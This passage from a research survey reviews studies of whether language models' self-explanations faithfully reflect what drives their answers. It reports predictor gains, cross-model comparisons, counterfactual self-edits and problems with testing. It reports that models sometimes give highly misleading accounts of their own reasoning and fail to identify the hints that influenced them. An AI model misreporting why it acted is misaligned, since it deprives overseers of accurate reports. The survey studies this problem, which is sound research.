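Some explanations did harm, which the average doesn't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, including GPT-5.2's explanation that it preferred not to take active measures. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not in sex or race. The researchers therefore suspect that the misleading explanations come mainly from the models' difficulty in describing how they use relevant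 features, rather than from hidden social bias.

A perfect gain is impossible if the model's answers vary. The researchers estimated the highest possible gain by sampling two models many times and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always gave the model's most likely answer. This limit was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, whereas their explanations achieved about 35% each. Random variation therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

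The result also depends on the predictor. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from Llama's step-by-step reasoning fell from 24.0 to 17.9 percentage points. In one example, the predictor correctly guessed that the model would name El Temür as the suspected killer of a Mongol ruler, but after reading the model's reasoning about another question, it wrongly guessed that the model would decline to answer. A predictor that misuses a sound explanation can therefore produce a low score.

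#### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor by listing relevant considerations, even if it didn't come from the model being explained. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
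|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than those written by another model, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Some models could have obtained it by reading their own chain of thought, but the Gemma models don't write one and still had an advantage. The difference is small. Between 88% and 95% of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of it doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

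Karvonen and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in a different way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict itself and the other model from the same amount and kind of data. A model that could draw on information about its own internal state should have predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, but neither did. They note that a study of hints with the same two models did find this advantage. Their own experiment tested predictions rather than explanations, so it doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues.

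Before any such training, models can be very poor at identifying what influenced them. Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether their answer would change if a hint or a user's opinion were removed from the prompt. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, whether or not that was correct. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B almost always answered no, and identified only 19% of the influential hints and none of the influential opinions. Qwen3-8B would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that included only influential hints.

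#### Yes-or-no questions and real conversations

The questions Mayne and colleagues used limit what their results can show. Each has two possible answers, and all but the moral dilemmas describe a person by a short list of features. An explanation can greatly help predict the answer by naming the important feature and the direction of its effect. Predicting a long written answer is much harder, and the researchers consider extending their measure to free text an open problem. They also studied the models in situations with no clear incentive to conceal anything.

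Karvonen and colleagues studied less tidy behaviour, mostly from real conversations with users. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It usually stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function actually returns 2 to 11. An automated investigator rewrote the prompt in several ways and traced the error to the parameter names. When it renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

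Nobody had listed parameter names in advance as a possible influence, whereas the designers of a table of patient data list age and blood pressure. Even here, the researchers treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. They expect many of the investigator's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes.

### Edits written by the model itself

A researcher can also ask a model to change an input just enough to reverse its own answer. A model that can identify what its answer depends on should be able to do this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each model classified a text, edited it to get a different label, and then classified the edited version. The main score was the flip rate, the share of edits that changed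 the label.

Larger models did much better. Model size and flip rate had a correlation of 0.87, and each doubling in size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in flip rate. Larger models also made a greater share of their changes to words that people had marked as evidence.

When the model was prompted to identify the reasons for its answer and then edit those parts of the text, its edits were smaller and agreed better with human annotations, but they reversed its answer less often. This is another case in which more plausible explanations were not more faithful. Edits usually reversed the answer most often when the original classification and the request for an edit were in the same conversation.

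A high flip rate is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because any competent writer can turn a positive review into a negative one by replacing "fantastic" with "dreadful", and a competent classifier will then label it negative. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original texts, which rules out complete rewrites, but they didn't compare a model's own edits with those of another model. That comparison would show whether larger models have more self-knowledge or are just better at the task.

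### Answers that vary between runs

In July 2026 Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. One of their objections is that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, one run before an edit and one run after it will give different answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, even if the edit has no effect. When the answers differ, a test that relies on single runs would count the explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning an irrelevant edit.

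They also object that unnatural edits can make a model refuse to answer, and that test inputs written by a language model may contain patterns the tested model can exploit. Asking for an explanation can itself change the answer, so a model may not behave exactly as it does when it only answers.

These are good reasons to distrust many published rates, but researchers can address some of the problems. Arcuschin and colleagues generated 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76% of those models' unfaithful pairs still met the conditions. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses for each version of a prompt and counted an edit as influential only if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. For the model that says "yes" 70% of the time, a change that large is more than four times the standard error, so it is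 very unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers can also compare each edit with a harmless one, such as a change in punctuation, to measure how sensitive the model is to wording in general.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches what happened inside the model. More samples can't resolve this objection. Arcuschin and colleagues accept a similar limit, and regard the "behavioural faithfulness" they measure as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to match the internal computation.

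Herrewijnen and colleagues propose paying more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions, for example by presenting arguments that a doctor can examine. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so explanations would still need to be tested for faithfulness. Fully investigating one behaviour with Karvonen and colleagues' method costs about $1 to $2, so a developer who needs to check a particular explanation can afford to test it repeatedly.
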